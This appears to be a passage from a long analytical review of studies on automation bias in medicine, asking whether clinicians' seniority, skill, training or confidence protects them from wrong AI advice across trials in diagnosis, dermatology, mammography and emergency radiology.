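The claim about senior doctors comes from Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda of the Campus Bio-Medico university in Rome, who discussed the trial in a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*. Ciccozzi told the Italian news agency LaPresse that doctors with over ten years' experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. Branda said that training in AI does not protect doctors and can make them more vulnerable, because feeling competent makes them less careful.

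The trial's abstract doesn't report results by experience. LaPresse doesn't report how many senior doctors took part, how large the difference was, or whether Qazi and colleagues planned the comparison before they saw the results. Planning matters because researchers who divide their participants in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance.

The trial's small size is a more basic problem. The overall effect of 14 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. If exactly half of the doctors had over ten years' experience, the margin of error for the difference between the two halves would be about twice as wide, or 11 points. Wrong advice would have to reduce senior doctors' performance by about 20 points and junior doctors' by about 8 for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. If only a quarter of the doctors were senior, each trial group would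 have five or six of them, and the margin would be about 13 points.

Even a real difference could have causes other than senior doctors being more gullible. They may have consulted ChatGPT more often without trusting its answers any more than junior doctors did. They may also have gained more from the error-free advice, which would widen the gap between senior doctors who received it and those who received wrong advice, even if the wrong advice did them no extra harm. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how often senior and junior doctors consulted ChatGPT and how well both groups did without it.

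For now, the claim is a reason to run a larger trial. It is not good evidence that experience makes doctors more vulnerable.

### Would a colleague's mistake do the same damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object instead that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any adviser, human or machine. If a trusted colleague had suggested the same wrong diagnoses, the doctors might have done just as badly.

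*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a paper on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, describes an older experiment in which physicians accepted correct suggested diagnoses more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The paper suggests this happens because a suggested diagnosis makes doctors favour information that confirms it. A colleague's suggestion could have this effect as easily as a computer's.

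A control group could settle the matter. Some doctors would receive the same planted errors, word for word, as the opinion of a human colleague. Others would receive the error-free advice under the colleague's name. Researchers could then subtract one effect from the other:

extra effect of the machine = (score with right machine advice − score with wrong machine advice) − (score with right human advice − score with wrong human advice)

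Suppose the difference between right and wrong advice is 14 points when the advice comes from ChatGPT and 13 points when it comes from a colleague. Almost all of the effect would then come from the information itself. If the difference were only 5 points with a colleague, the other 9 would reflect how doctors treat a machine. Adding a group that received no advice would show how far wrong advice from each source pushed doctors below their unaided level.

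If researchers tested experience in this way, the colleague's rank would matter. A consultant might reject a diagnosis from a resident but accept the same diagnosis from ChatGPT, while a resident might accept it from either. The researchers would need to describe the colleague in the same way to everybody, and then compare junior and senior doctors within each group.

The objection affects the remedy, because if doctors are vulnerable to wrong suggestions in general, teaching them about the weaknesses of language models may achieve little. But the trial's result is just as worrying for patients whether or not their doctors would also have believed a colleague. The doctors may also still have shown automation bias, since a doctor who lets ChatGPT replace her own checking shows it even if she would do the same with a human adviser.

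### Harmful advice in neurocritical care

A larger experiment found a much bigger effect. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, the physician Brian Hudes describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, in which 225 physicians worked through written cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as stroke and brain injury. The physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the AI advice was deliberately steered towards a harmful choice, and 2.0% of the time when it was not.

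Only two of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice. Yet about half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so many physicians must have chosen safely without suspecting the adviser. They may have recognised that a particular recommendation was bad for the patient. Clinical knowledge could plausibly help with that, even if it doesn't help doctors spot a manipulated system.

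Hudes reports no breakdown by experience. If experienced doctors made up half of the sample and had the same advantage of roughly 10 percentage points as in the image experiments, they would have made harmful decisions about 44% of the time, and less experienced doctors about 54%. An advantage of that size would be useful, but too small to rely on safely as the main defence against harmful advice.

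Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies to this experiment. Both figures come from doctors who had AI advice, so these figures can't show how many of the harmful decisions doctors would also have made if a human specialist had given the same recommendation.

### Primary care physicians and skin disease

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 153 primary care physicians, 320 medical students and 623 laypeople. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

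The physicians and students each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three possible diagnoses per photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a type of skin lymphoma. The AI system's advice was right for about 79% of the photographs. Laypeople had the much easier task of deciding whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole.

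The researchers also varied how the system explained its predictions. Some participants saw only the prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images. A conventional image-recognition model made every diagnosis, and GPT-4V only wrote reasons for it. The study is therefore better evidence about how persuasive a language model is than about its diagnostic mistakes.

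| Group | Task | Correct unaided | Change after right advice | Change after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Melanoma or harmless mole | 69.7% | +8.6 to +13.4 points | −14.6 to −21.1 points |
| Primary care physicians | Name the disease | 11.5% | about +27 points | 2 points or less |

The ranges for laypeople run from the prediction alone to the written explanation, which produced the largest gain when the system was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The 27-point gain for physicians is an estimate that assumes wrong advice had no effect. Their first-choice accuracy on the four main diseases rose by 21.5 points overall, and the advice was right in about eight of every ten of those cases, so I divided 21.5 by 0.8.

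Written explanations did not have the same effect on the physicians. They gained 17.7 points with GPT-4V's explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, although that difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to wrong advice and that expertise acted as a "cognitive firewall". Students relied on the advice more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

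In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians form their own diagnosis and use what they have learned to judge the system's answer. This is hard to reconcile with the physicians' unaided accuracy of 11.5%, which means their own diagnosis was usually wrong.

### How many correct answers could the physicians lose?

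At 11.5%, physicians could have lost at most about 12 percentage points, even if they had copied all the system's mistakes. Laypeople could have lost about 70. Physicians may therefore have seemed resilient partly because they had less room to fall (a floor effect).

Only about half of the physicians, roughly 76, answered before they saw the advice. Each of them received wrong advice on two or three photographs, or about 190 decisions in total. If they were initially right on 11.5% of these, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct answers, or five or six for each type of explanation.

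The accuracy of laypeople with written explanations fell 21.1 points from about 70%, a loss of roughly three in ten of their correct answers. If physicians had lost correct answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points, which a study of this size could easily miss.

The physicians could also follow wrong advice without becoming less accurate, because their own diagnosis was already wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong one would show automation bias, but her score would stay at zero. A better test of resilience would count how often the physicians gave the system's wrong diagnosis.

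Correct advice helped the physicians a great deal, but they often seem to have listed the system's diagnosis second or third. The share of cases in which the correct disease appeared anywhere in their three answers rose by 43.5 points, twice as much as their first-choice accuracy. Adding a diagnosis to a list is a cautious way to use advice, and a wrong addition lowers this kind of score only if it pushes out a correct answer.

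Doctors with higher baseline accuracy do give up correct answers after seeing a language model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a model's help. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. They switched to a wrong answer in the other 35% or so of these cases (95% confidence interval about 22% to 49%).

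Many of these physicians' initial answers were correct, so the result shows better than the skin study how doctors behave when they know the answer. They abandoned 8% of their correct answers when the model's wrong advice came without a supporting citation, but 65% when it came with one. The questions with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but these doctors do not seem resilient to wrong advice. In the same study, helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one, mostly because the model was right far more often than it was wrong.

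### Who counts as deferential?

Medical students provide the best evidence against a floor effect because they did the same task as the physicians. If the students scored no higher than the physicians without advice, but wrong advice lowered their scores more, the difficulty of the task could not explain why the physicians' scores held steady.

Xu and colleagues classed participants as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the system was right. Deference was about 7 percentage points more common among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was also less common among participants with more expertise in skin disease.

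This measure confuses following the advice with not knowing the answer. Suppose a physician ignores the system completely and is right 11.5% of the time. If the system gives wrong advice on two photographs, she has a 78% chance of getting both wrong, and if it gives wrong advice on three, she has a 69% chance of getting them all wrong. If she does, and gets something right elsewhere, the researchers would count her as deferential although she never used the advice. A physician who also ignores the system but is right 30% of the time would be counted as deferential only 49% of the time with two photographs and 34% with three.

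Students probably knew less about skin disease than physicians, so more of them would count as deferential even if the advice influenced both groups equally. The 7-point difference is therefore weak evidence that physicians resist the advice better.

The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people were worse at the task without help. Deferential physicians were about 19 percentage points less accurate without help than other physicians. Some of that gap follows from the definition, because a physician has to answer at least one wrong-advice case correctly to avoid being classed as deferential, and skilled physicians are more likely to do so.

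The finding is more convincing for laypeople. Someone who ignores the system and is right 70% of the time has only about a 9% chance of being wrong on both images with wrong advice, so laypeople labelled deferential are more likely to have followed the advice than to have made both mistakes on their own. Deferential laypeople were right on 65.8% of images before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the others. People who are worse at a task seem somewhat more likely to follow the machine, at least when they have no medical training.

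### Does it help to answer first?

The result on physicians' resilience comes from participants who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the system's. The remaining participants saw the advice before answering, then answered again with it hidden. Xu and colleagues report that wrong advice harmed both laypeople and physicians more when it came first.

Among physicians, whether the AI's advice came before or after their own answer mattered most for written explanations. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw GPT-4V's explanation first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, calls this a weak point in the firewall.

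The size of this effect is very uncertain. The four types of explanation and two orders made eight groups of about 19 physicians each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Across all types of explanation, physicians' final accuracy was only 2 points lower when the advice came first (95% confidence interval from 9 points lower to 5 points higher). The Milan mammography experiment also found only a small advantage for radiologists who answered first.

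Still, the order may help explain why the two trials disagree. The doctors in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT while they worked on a case, and some may have read its diagnosis before reaching their own. If experience protects doctors by giving them an independent diagnosis to compare with the model's, it will protect them less when they read the model's first.

### Students, doctors and senior doctors

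The two claims about experience can both be true because they are about different groups. Xu and colleagues compared medical students with qualified physicians, who had six years of practice on average. Ciccozzi and Branda's claim is about how doctors with more than ten years' experience differ from their younger, already qualified colleagues. Medical training and the first few years of practice could make doctors better at rejecting wrong advice, while later decades add nothing or even reverse some of the gain.

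Columbia DBMI overstates the preprint's results when it says that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". The preprint compares students with physicians and relates deference to expertise in skin disease. It reports no steady rise in resilience between physicians with one year of practice and those with 25.

A larger trial, with about 120 doctors, half of them senior, could test the claim about senior doctors directly. If scores varied as much as they did in the Pakistan trial, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the two groups in how much wrong advice lowered their scores. The neurocritical care experiment had 225 physicians, so breaking down its results by years of practice might already provide a better test than the Pakistan trial could.

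## Is it seniority or skill at the task that protects?

It is still unclear whether seniority, skill at the task or confidence protects clinicians from wrong advice. In experiments that group clinicians by years of practice or training, the senior group often resists wrong advice better. But in a study of 140 radiologists, neither years of practice nor measured skill reliably predicted who did better with AI. In two small experiments, the senior group resisted wrong advice better even though it was hardly more accurate on its own, so something other than skill, possibly confidence, may explain part of the advantage.

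### What a count of studies can show

Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' scoping review, 34 examined expertise. The reviewers counted the results as follows.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Improvement with AI | Similar in 9 studies, larger for non-experts in 6, larger for experts in 2 |
| Agreement with the AI | Experts agreed less often in 5 studies, no clear relation in 5 |
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | Lower among experts in 4 studies, no relation in 1 |
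| Following wrong advice | Experts less likely to follow it in 2 studies |

Only the last row, which refers to experiments by Gaube and colleagues (2021) and Wang and colleagues (2023), directly concerns automation bias. The other rows fit almost any view of expertise. Experts may improve less because they had fewer mistakes to correct, and may agree less often because they reject good advice.

A count like this can't show how large an effect is. Suppose that experts follow a system 10 percentage points less often than non-experts, and that ten studies each compare 43 people from each group (the median study in the review had 86 participants). If the standard deviation within each group is 25 points, each study has slightly less than an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Four or five of the ten would report that experts agree with the system less often, and the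 rest would report no clear relation. That is close to the even split Jackson and colleagues found, but a larger effect in noisier studies or a smaller effect in more precise ones would produce the same split.

The review counts *Deep Learning for Chest X-ray Diagnosis* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) as one of the two studies in which experts gained more from AI, but the junior radiologists in that study gained slightly more than the seniors. With AI, the juniors' average score rose from 593 to 613 and the seniors' from 599 to 616. Only the seniors' rise was statistically significant, which may be why the reviewers classified the study as they did. Everyone read one set of 50 X-rays without AI and then a different set with it, so easier X-rays in the second set could explain some of the gains.

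The classification also depends on the reviewers' judgement. The preprint of *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) lists four studies in which experts agreed with the system less often and seven with no clear relation between expertise and agreement. The published version lists five of each, although both cover 45 studies from the same search.

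The studies also defined experts differently. A qualified hospital doctor could be the expert when compared with residents and the non-expert when compared with subspecialists, so the count combines the effects of quite different amounts of training.

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants. This rule excluded 222 papers at the final stage of screening, almost five for every paper that remained. They had a good reason for it, because expertise is a property of people, and six radiologists can't represent all radiologists however many images they read. But the rule also excludes most of the experiments that measure responses to wrong advice in detail, such as the Cologne mammography experiment, which had 27 radiologists, and the aneurysm experiment, which had nine readers.

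Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics, so the review offers little evidence about how experts behave when a patient's treatment depends on their decision.

### Do years of practice predict who gains from AI?

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the main test of seniority as a predictor. In the analysis, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. A 2019 AI model called CheXpert gave its own probabilities for the same findings.

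Of the 140 radiologists, 107 read 60 cases each, half with AI and half without. The other 33, who worked for a Vietnamese health system, read the same 60 cases both with and without AI, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The reference answer was the average of the probabilities given by five experienced chest radiologists. If the reference was 95% and a radiologist said 80%, the error was 15 points. The researchers measured AI's effect as the reduction in this error.

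AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. After a correction for chance variation, average error fell by 0.47 points in the half of radiologists who benefited most and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. These numbers look small because most findings were absent from most X-rays and easy to rule out. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 points for the best radiologist to 14 for the worst.

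Yu and colleagues then tried to predict who would benefit, using years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. None of these factors predicted benefit, alone or together. When all three were combined in one model, the radiologists predicted to benefit more reduced their error by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.3, so experience could still have a modest effect, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the variation between radiologists.

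The finding by Yu and colleagues doesn't contradict the experiments in which experienced readers resisted wrong advice better, because Yu and colleagues tried to predict the overall effect of AI. Suppose a junior radiologist corrects five mistakes thanks to good advice and makes four new ones because of bad advice, while a senior colleague corrects two and makes one. Both end up with one more correct answer, so a study of their overall improvement would find no difference between them, even though bad advice misled the junior four times as often.

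The accuracy of the advice mattered much more than the radiologist's background. Radiologists' error fell by about 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but rose by about 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Only 371 judgements were in the second group, compared with 176,130 in the first, so these large AI errors had little influence on a radiologist's overall result. Testing whether seniority protects would require comparing senior and junior radiologists on those errors alone.

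### Why weak readers can seem to gain the most

Skill at the task was little better than seniority at predicting how much radiologists benefited from AI. This is surprising, since less accurate radiologists make more mistakes for the AI to correct. Yu and colleagues show that a statistical artefact can easily make less accurate radiologists appear to benefit more.

Two equally skilled radiologists might each have a true average error of 10 points. In the unaided round, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. They then use an AI system that has no effect, and both have an error of 10. The first seems to be a weak reader who improved by 2 points, and the second a strong reader whom the AI harmed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good or bad results to be followed by results closer to the average.

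The size of the artefact depends on how much of the variation in unaided scores comes from chance. If AI helps everyone equally, then the improvement that seems to go with each extra point of unaided error is:

apparent slope = variance from chance ÷ (variance from real skill + variance from chance)

When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.31 points more benefit. Chance alone would produce that slope if it accounted for 31% of the variation in unaided scores.

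They measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the improvement on another, so that bad luck on the first set couldn't count as improvement on the second. The relationship between skill and benefit was then no longer statistically significant. Weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more on three of the 15 findings, but none of these results remained significant after correction for running 15 tests.

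Radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally also more accurate with AI. So a patient is better off with a skilled reader, whether or not skill makes that reader harder to mislead.

There is some evidence that skill affects deference itself. In Xu and colleagues' skin study, the laypeople who deferred most to the system were the least accurate without it. Among clinicians, skill is harder to isolate because it usually increases with years of experience. In the Swedish eardrum experiment, the most experienced doctors were also the most accurate without assistance, so either experience or skill could explain why they had the lowest rate of harmful reversals.

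### Does longer training help?

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians by training instead of years in practice. In the experiment, 259 clinicians decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included a chest X-ray. An AI system scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

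When the system's scores were wrong, treatment accuracy fell from 62% without AI to 50% with it. It fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training.

These figures may understate the physicians' advantage. In a second group, a message asking clinicians to decide for themselves replaced each wrong score. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants were 13 points more accurate with this message than with the wrong score, but physicians only 2 points. Believing the wrong scores may therefore explain little of the physicians' 10-point fall. However, the message itself made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated, so physicians might have done better with no message.

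Familiarity with decision support made less difference. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used such systems before and by 12 among those who hadn't. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, which could explain the gap. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test any of these subgroup differences for statistical significance because the study was too small to do so reliably.

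### Equal accuracy, unequal resistance

A preprint on autism diagnosis seems to show a much stronger effect of training. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from written notes whether children needed an autism evaluation. Eleven had completed their medical training and ten had not. Each clinician judged two children without software and two with software that highlighted relevant behaviour in the notes and suggested a diagnosis.

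| Software | Correct, still in training | Correct, training complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Right suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

In a study by Leroy and colleagues, trainees got every case wrong when the software was wrong, while fully trained clinicians did about as well as they did without it. When the software was right, trainees did better than the trained clinicians. The effect of wrong advice depended on training, and this interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

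But the bottom row contains only ten decisions. If training made no difference, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four correct answers came from trained clinicians. The significance test also treats each clinician's two decisions as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Six of the ten decisions concerned one child, "River", whose notes included a sentence, which the researchers had meant to remove, saying that River had autism. The software wrongly suggested that River did not have autism, so a clinician could reject the suggestion by reading the notes carefully. Without River, the comparison is between two decisions by trainees, both wrong, and two by trained clinicians, both right.

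Still, the two groups in this study were about equally accurate without the software. So were the most and least experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment, yet false alarms lowered accuracy only in the least experienced group. If unaided accuracy protected clinicians, the two groups in each study should have resisted wrong advice about equally well. But with so few decisions, the groups could easily have differed in skill despite their similar unaided scores.

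### Confidence without skill

Confidence could explain this pattern. In the autism study, clinicians rated their confidence in each decision from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). Fully trained clinicians averaged 1.48 and trainees 0.92, a statistically significant difference. But the trained clinicians were not measurably better at the task. They made the right decision 64% of the time, compared with 60% for trainees, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

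Confident clinicians may resist wrong advice because they trust their own judgement, even if they are not good at spotting errors. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2021 pilot study by Micocci and colleagues in which more self-confident general practitioners were less likely to follow wrong advice. They also cite Tschandl and colleagues (2020) and Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that less confident clinicians more often switched to the system's answer when it differed from their own.

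The software can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In the autism study, trainees' average confidence rose from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it, while their accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Across both groups, confidence was about the same when the suggestion was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31), so a clinician's confidence was little help in spotting errors. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a precancerous condition of the gullet, also found that experts were more confident than non-experts whether or not the AI was right.

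Confidence should be more useful if it matches a clinician's accuracy, because she can then keep to her judgement when she is probably right and reconsider when she is probably wrong. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, tested this idea with 227 radiologists in an enlarged version of the dataset that Yu and colleagues used. He compared each radiologist's average confidence with the share of her judgements that agreed with the expert panel. A radiologist who is 98% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 8 points. Like Yu and colleagues, he measured confidence and accuracy on different cases from those he used to measure improvement.

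On average, AI raised accuracy by only half a percentage point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller confidence gap gained more, about half a point per standard deviation of the gap. Among those with similar gaps, less accurate radiologists gained more, about 0.7 points per standard deviation of accuracy. Accuracy on its own was a weaker predictor and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

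Martin's study is a reanalysis, not an independent replication. He did not preregister it, and neither relationship was statistically significant among the 140 radiologists he tried to match to Yu and colleagues' original sample. He also measured overall improvement, so well-calibrated radiologists may have gained more by making better use of good advice, even if they were no better at resisting bad advice.

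## Are experts more exposed on hard cases and outside their own speciality?

Experts probably lose some of their protection on hard cases, and may lose most of it when the software fails to flag a problem. The evidence that the software harms them more than it harms less skilled colleagues is much weaker, because it comes from only six readers in one British study of breast screening. When the software explicitly gives a wrong answer, specialists seem to reject it more often than other doctors, even on difficult images.

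### Why difficulty should matter

A clinician whose diagnosis conflicts with the system's has to weigh her own evidence against the advice. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, if her errors and the system's are independent, the rule is:

odds that she is right after the advice = odds before the advice × (1 − a) ÷ a

Suppose the system is right in 85% of cases. On a routine mammogram, a specialist is 95% sure that she sees cancer. If the system disagrees, her odds should fall from 19 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. That leaves her 77% sure, so she keeps her diagnosis. On a hard mammogram she starts out only 65% sure, and the same disagreement should leave her 25% sure, so she changes her mind. A trainee might be only 65% sure on the routine mammogram and would change her mind there too. The specialist therefore resists the system better than the trainee on the routine case but not on the hard one.

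However, 85% is an average across all cases. If the system is right on only half of the hard ones, its disagreement is no evidence that the specialist is wrong, and she should remain 65% sure. A clinician who knows only the average will trust the system too much on the cases where it is least accurate.

If this argument is right, experts' advantage will shrink on hard cases, but they won't necessarily do worse than novices. Experts could still lose more correct answers than novices because of a floor effect, since novices have fewer correct answers to lose.

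### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The idea that expertise shifts over-reliance towards hard cases draws heavily on work by researchers at City University in London. They studied R2 ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection program that marked suspicious regions on mammograms. It placed about two marks per patient, many of them false alarms.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 breast screening readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The researchers chose many cancers that the CAD program had missed. The readers found so few of these that the researchers wondered whether the cancers were visible at all, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the program.

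| Cancers | Number | Found with the program | Found without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% | −16 points |

The unmarked cancers were also hard for people, since readers without the program found fewer than half of them. Six senior readers later re-examined all 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the difference on unmarked cancers was still 21 percentage points (33% versus 54%).

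Some of this difference may have nothing to do with the missing marks. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with the program also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers and recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance explains the 9-point difference on correctly marked cancers, it leaves about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers unexplained. Lower qualifications probably don't explain the difference, because 12 of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

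The medical news site Patient Care reports a smaller effect in another study of computer-aided detection. Of the cancers the software did not mark, doctors found 37.4% without the software and 30.1% with it. They found about 83% of the marked cancers either way.

All 20 readers in the first group had used ImageChecker in an earlier trial, where an unmarked mammogram was fairly reassuring. A third of the women in that trial had cancer, but between one in 12 and one in four of those with unmarked mammograms did, depending on the set. In the new set, one in three women with unmarked mammograms had cancer. Some readers didn't notice that the program had become less reliable. Four of the ten who returned a questionnaire thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

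The experiment by Alberdi and colleagues suggests that qualified readers make omission errors on hard cancer cases. It didn't compare readers by skill, so it isn't evidence that the best readers make more of these errors.

### Six readers and fifteen cancers

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) used data from the earlier trial to look for differences in how ImageChecker affected readers of different skill. The trial's 50 readers were 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. They had judged the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with ImageChecker and once without it, in random order. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average, and no evidence that the program affected more and less able readers differently.

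The new analysis measured each reader's skill without the program:

skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy women recalled

Readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76, on a scale where recalling women at random would score about 0 and perfect reading would score 1. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it without the program.

Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of how the program's effect varied with skill and difficulty. They used the resulting pattern to divide the readers at a skill score of 0.65, and the cancers according to whether at least half of the readers had missed them. They report two main results:

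| Readers | Cancers | Change in sensitivity with the program | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 less able | 45 easier | +1.6 points | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| 6 most able | 15 harder | −14.5 points | −25.7 to −3.4 |

The benefit is about one extra cancer found in every 60 readings. The harm is much larger but is based on far fewer decisions. Without the program, the six best readers recalled the harder cancers in 36 of 89 decisions (40%). A fall of 14.5 percentage points means about 13 fewer recalls, or roughly two more missed cancers per reader. That would lower their sensitivity to about 26%, slightly below the 29% that the other 44 readers achieved without the program.

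The program also did worse on the cancers that people found hard, correctly marking only 4 of these 15, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. Anyone who judged it by its results on the easier cancers would therefore have overestimated its value on the harder ones.

The size of the harm is doubtful because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the program seemed to help and hurt, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. They described the analysis as exploratory.

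Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall. The researchers chose the six best readers using the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Most readers found the easier cancers, so a few lucky decisions on harder ones could help put a reader in the top group. The six found 11 percentage points more of the harder cancers than their colleagues did. If that lead was all luck, they would have lost about 11 points in a second unaided round. Some of it was presumably skill, so regression probably explains less than 11 points, but it could still account for much of the 14.5-point fall.

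The researchers considered this problem and dismissed it because skill and sensitivity were not significantly correlated across readers (p = 0.08). This is weak reassurance, since a p-value of 0.08 is compatible with a real correlation.

It is also unclear whether missing marks caused the fall. The researchers found no significant effect in either group when they analysed correctly marked cancers separately from the rest. Their model's largest estimated fall was for a correctly marked cancer of moderate difficulty. For a reader as skilled as the best one in the trial, the estimated chance of recalling it dropped from 71% to 28%. Over-reliance can't easily explain why a reader would miss a cancer the program had marked. She might have dismissed the mark as another false alarm, which would be under-reliance. But very few readers were that skilled, so the estimate may be mostly noise.

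This analysis is a good reason to test whether software harms skilled readers on hard cases, but it doesn't establish that it does.

### Emergency specialists and subtle pneumothorax

A recent study seems to show a much larger effect on specialists. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye to judge 20 chest X-rays. Ten showed a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and five of those were subtle. On the subtle cases, the share of specialists' answers that favoured a CT scan rose by 42.6 percentage points after they saw the AI system's output. The researchers comment that experience is therefore not a sufficient safeguard.

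The 42.6 points do not measure over-reliance, because every AI output in the study was correct, or improvement in diagnosis. Before seeing the AI output, physicians could answer that a pneumothorax was present, that it was absent, or that they were unsure and would order a CT scan. Only the last answer counted as wanting a scan. Afterwards, the researchers asked physicians directly whether they would order one. A specialist who first diagnosed the pneumothorax correctly and then said she wanted a scan therefore appeared to have changed her mind.

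In the published counts, the 53 specialists gave 265 answers on the subtle cases, and 146 of these favoured a scan after the AI output. In 68 of the 146, the specialist had already diagnosed the pneumothorax without help. Those 68 answers account for about 26 of the 42.6 points.

A more useful measure is how often physicians wanted a scan for the subtle cases they did not diagnose at first, after they saw the AI output.

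| Group | Diagnosed without AI | Rise in answers favouring a scan | Wanted a scan after not diagnosing it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 49.9% | 36.1 points | 177 of 298 (59%) |
| Residents | 57.6% | 26.8 points | 94 of 125 (75%) |
| Specialists | 62.6% | 42.6 points | 78 of 99 (79%) |

The change probably helped these patients, since a scan would have revealed a real pneumothorax. About a third of the answers counted in the last column came from physicians who were unsure and had already wanted a scan, so the AI output did not prompt all of these requests. But that share was similar in each group, and specialists acted on the correct alert at least as readily as residents did.

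Cırıl and colleagues also calculated how often physicians either diagnosed the subtle pneumothorax at first or wanted a scan afterwards. By this measure specialists gained 29.4 percentage points, general practitioners 29.7 and residents 31.9, so specialists responded no more strongly than the other groups. On X-rays without a pneumothorax, where a scan was unnecessary, the share of specialists' answers favouring one rose only slightly, from 7.9% to 11.3%.

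These figures should also be treated with caution, because 30.2% of all the pairs of answers were logically inconsistent. When the researchers excluded those pairs, the increase in answers favouring a scan on subtle cases was 18.6 points across all physicians, down from 35.2. The study shows that specialists also miss subtle findings and can benefit from a correct alert. It doesn't show what they would do if the system marked a healthy lung or overlooked a pneumothorax.

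### Reading X-rays outside one's speciality

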